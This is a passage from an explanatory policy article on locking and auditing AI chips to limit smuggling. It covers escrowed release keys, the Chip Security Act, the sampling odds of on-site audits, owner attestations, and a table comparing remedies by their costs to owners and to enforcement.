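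If a lock released itself whenever the authority seemed to have disappeared, owners could unlock a chip by disconnecting it. The release therefore has to depend on something owners can't fake, such as elapsed time or a message signed by a third party. Congress could give a spare key to an escrow agent, which would issue temporary licences for a few months after the authority closed. If Congress then decided not to replace the authority, the agent could publish messages that permanently release the locks. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if a key is stolen, which would also let the agent release the oldest chips first.

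### Audits and attestations

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass as part of the defence bill, would let the government rely on audits, attestations or location checks, none of which restricts what a chip does. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia representatives reacted to its technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", although Nvidia's trade association had called them "potentially infeasible".

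An auditor wouldn't have to check every chip. If 5% of a data centre's chips were missing, checking 60 positions at random would reveal at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inspectors would have to authenticate each chip, because an owner could leave a dummy in its place. The owner also has to let inspectors into the building, where they see how the equipment is arranged and may learn who the owner's customers are. But the owner can still run, modify and repair the chips without asking permission.

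Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. With one audit a year, a chip smuggled at a random time would be gone for about six months on average before anyone noticed, and would keep working after that. A chip with a 29-day licence would stop working after about two weeks on average. More frequent visits at short notice would narrow the gap, but would also disturb honest owners more often.

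Sending an inspector to count the university's eight chips would waste money. A signed statement would be much less intrusive, but it would rely on the owner's honesty. Huizenga's amendment would accept attestations from US-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries, and other organisations that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable. A German university would first have to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable. The amendment's conditions on repair and disposal could still discourage outside repair and resale.

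The Secretary could also require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so officials would still have discretion even if chips were unlocked. The consequences would be less severe, because an owner out of favour might face more inspections but its servers would keep running.

The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could eventually replace some visits if its makers built it only to verify claims. A company could use it to prove that all the chips it had bought were still connected in one data centre. An owner could also avoid more detailed questions by showing that its chips formed only small clusters. But the researchers say that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

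### The remedies compared

The table starts with a fail-closed lock with offline licensing and adds one remedy at a time. The remedies in the last two rows replace the lock. "Partly" means that the remedy reduces the harm without eliminating it.

| Remedy | Repair delay | Lost resale value | Blocked research | Subjection to discretion | What enforcement loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner override | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any hold over the owner |
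| Lock only on very large clusters | For small owners | For small owners | For small owners | For small owners | Owners may split clusters to avoid it |
| Fixed public rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Power to act against a known offender |
| Small-cluster baseline | For small owners | For small owners | For small owners | For small owners | Loopholes are hard to close |
| Fallback to 1% speed | Partly | No | No | No | Very little |
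| Full fail-open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Power to stop a smuggled chip |
| Longer licences | Partly | Partly | No | No | Thieves get the extra time too |
| Automatic transfer on resale | No | Yes | No | Partly | Checks on buyers before they start |
| Repair tools and immediate replacement licences | Yes | Partly | No | No | Up to one licence period per false claim |
| Research licences | No | No | Partly | No | Attackers may learn of flaws |
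| Independent inspection | No | No | Partly | Partly | Attackers may find mistakes sooner |
| Any three of five keys | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Speed, since three bodies must agree |
| End date | After the date | After the date | After the date | After the date | Smuggled chips unlock too |
| Notice, appeal and compensation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Dishonest owners can compute during appeals |
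| On-site audits instead of a lock | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Slow detection and no power to stop the chip |
| Attestations instead of a lock | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Relies on the owner's honesty |
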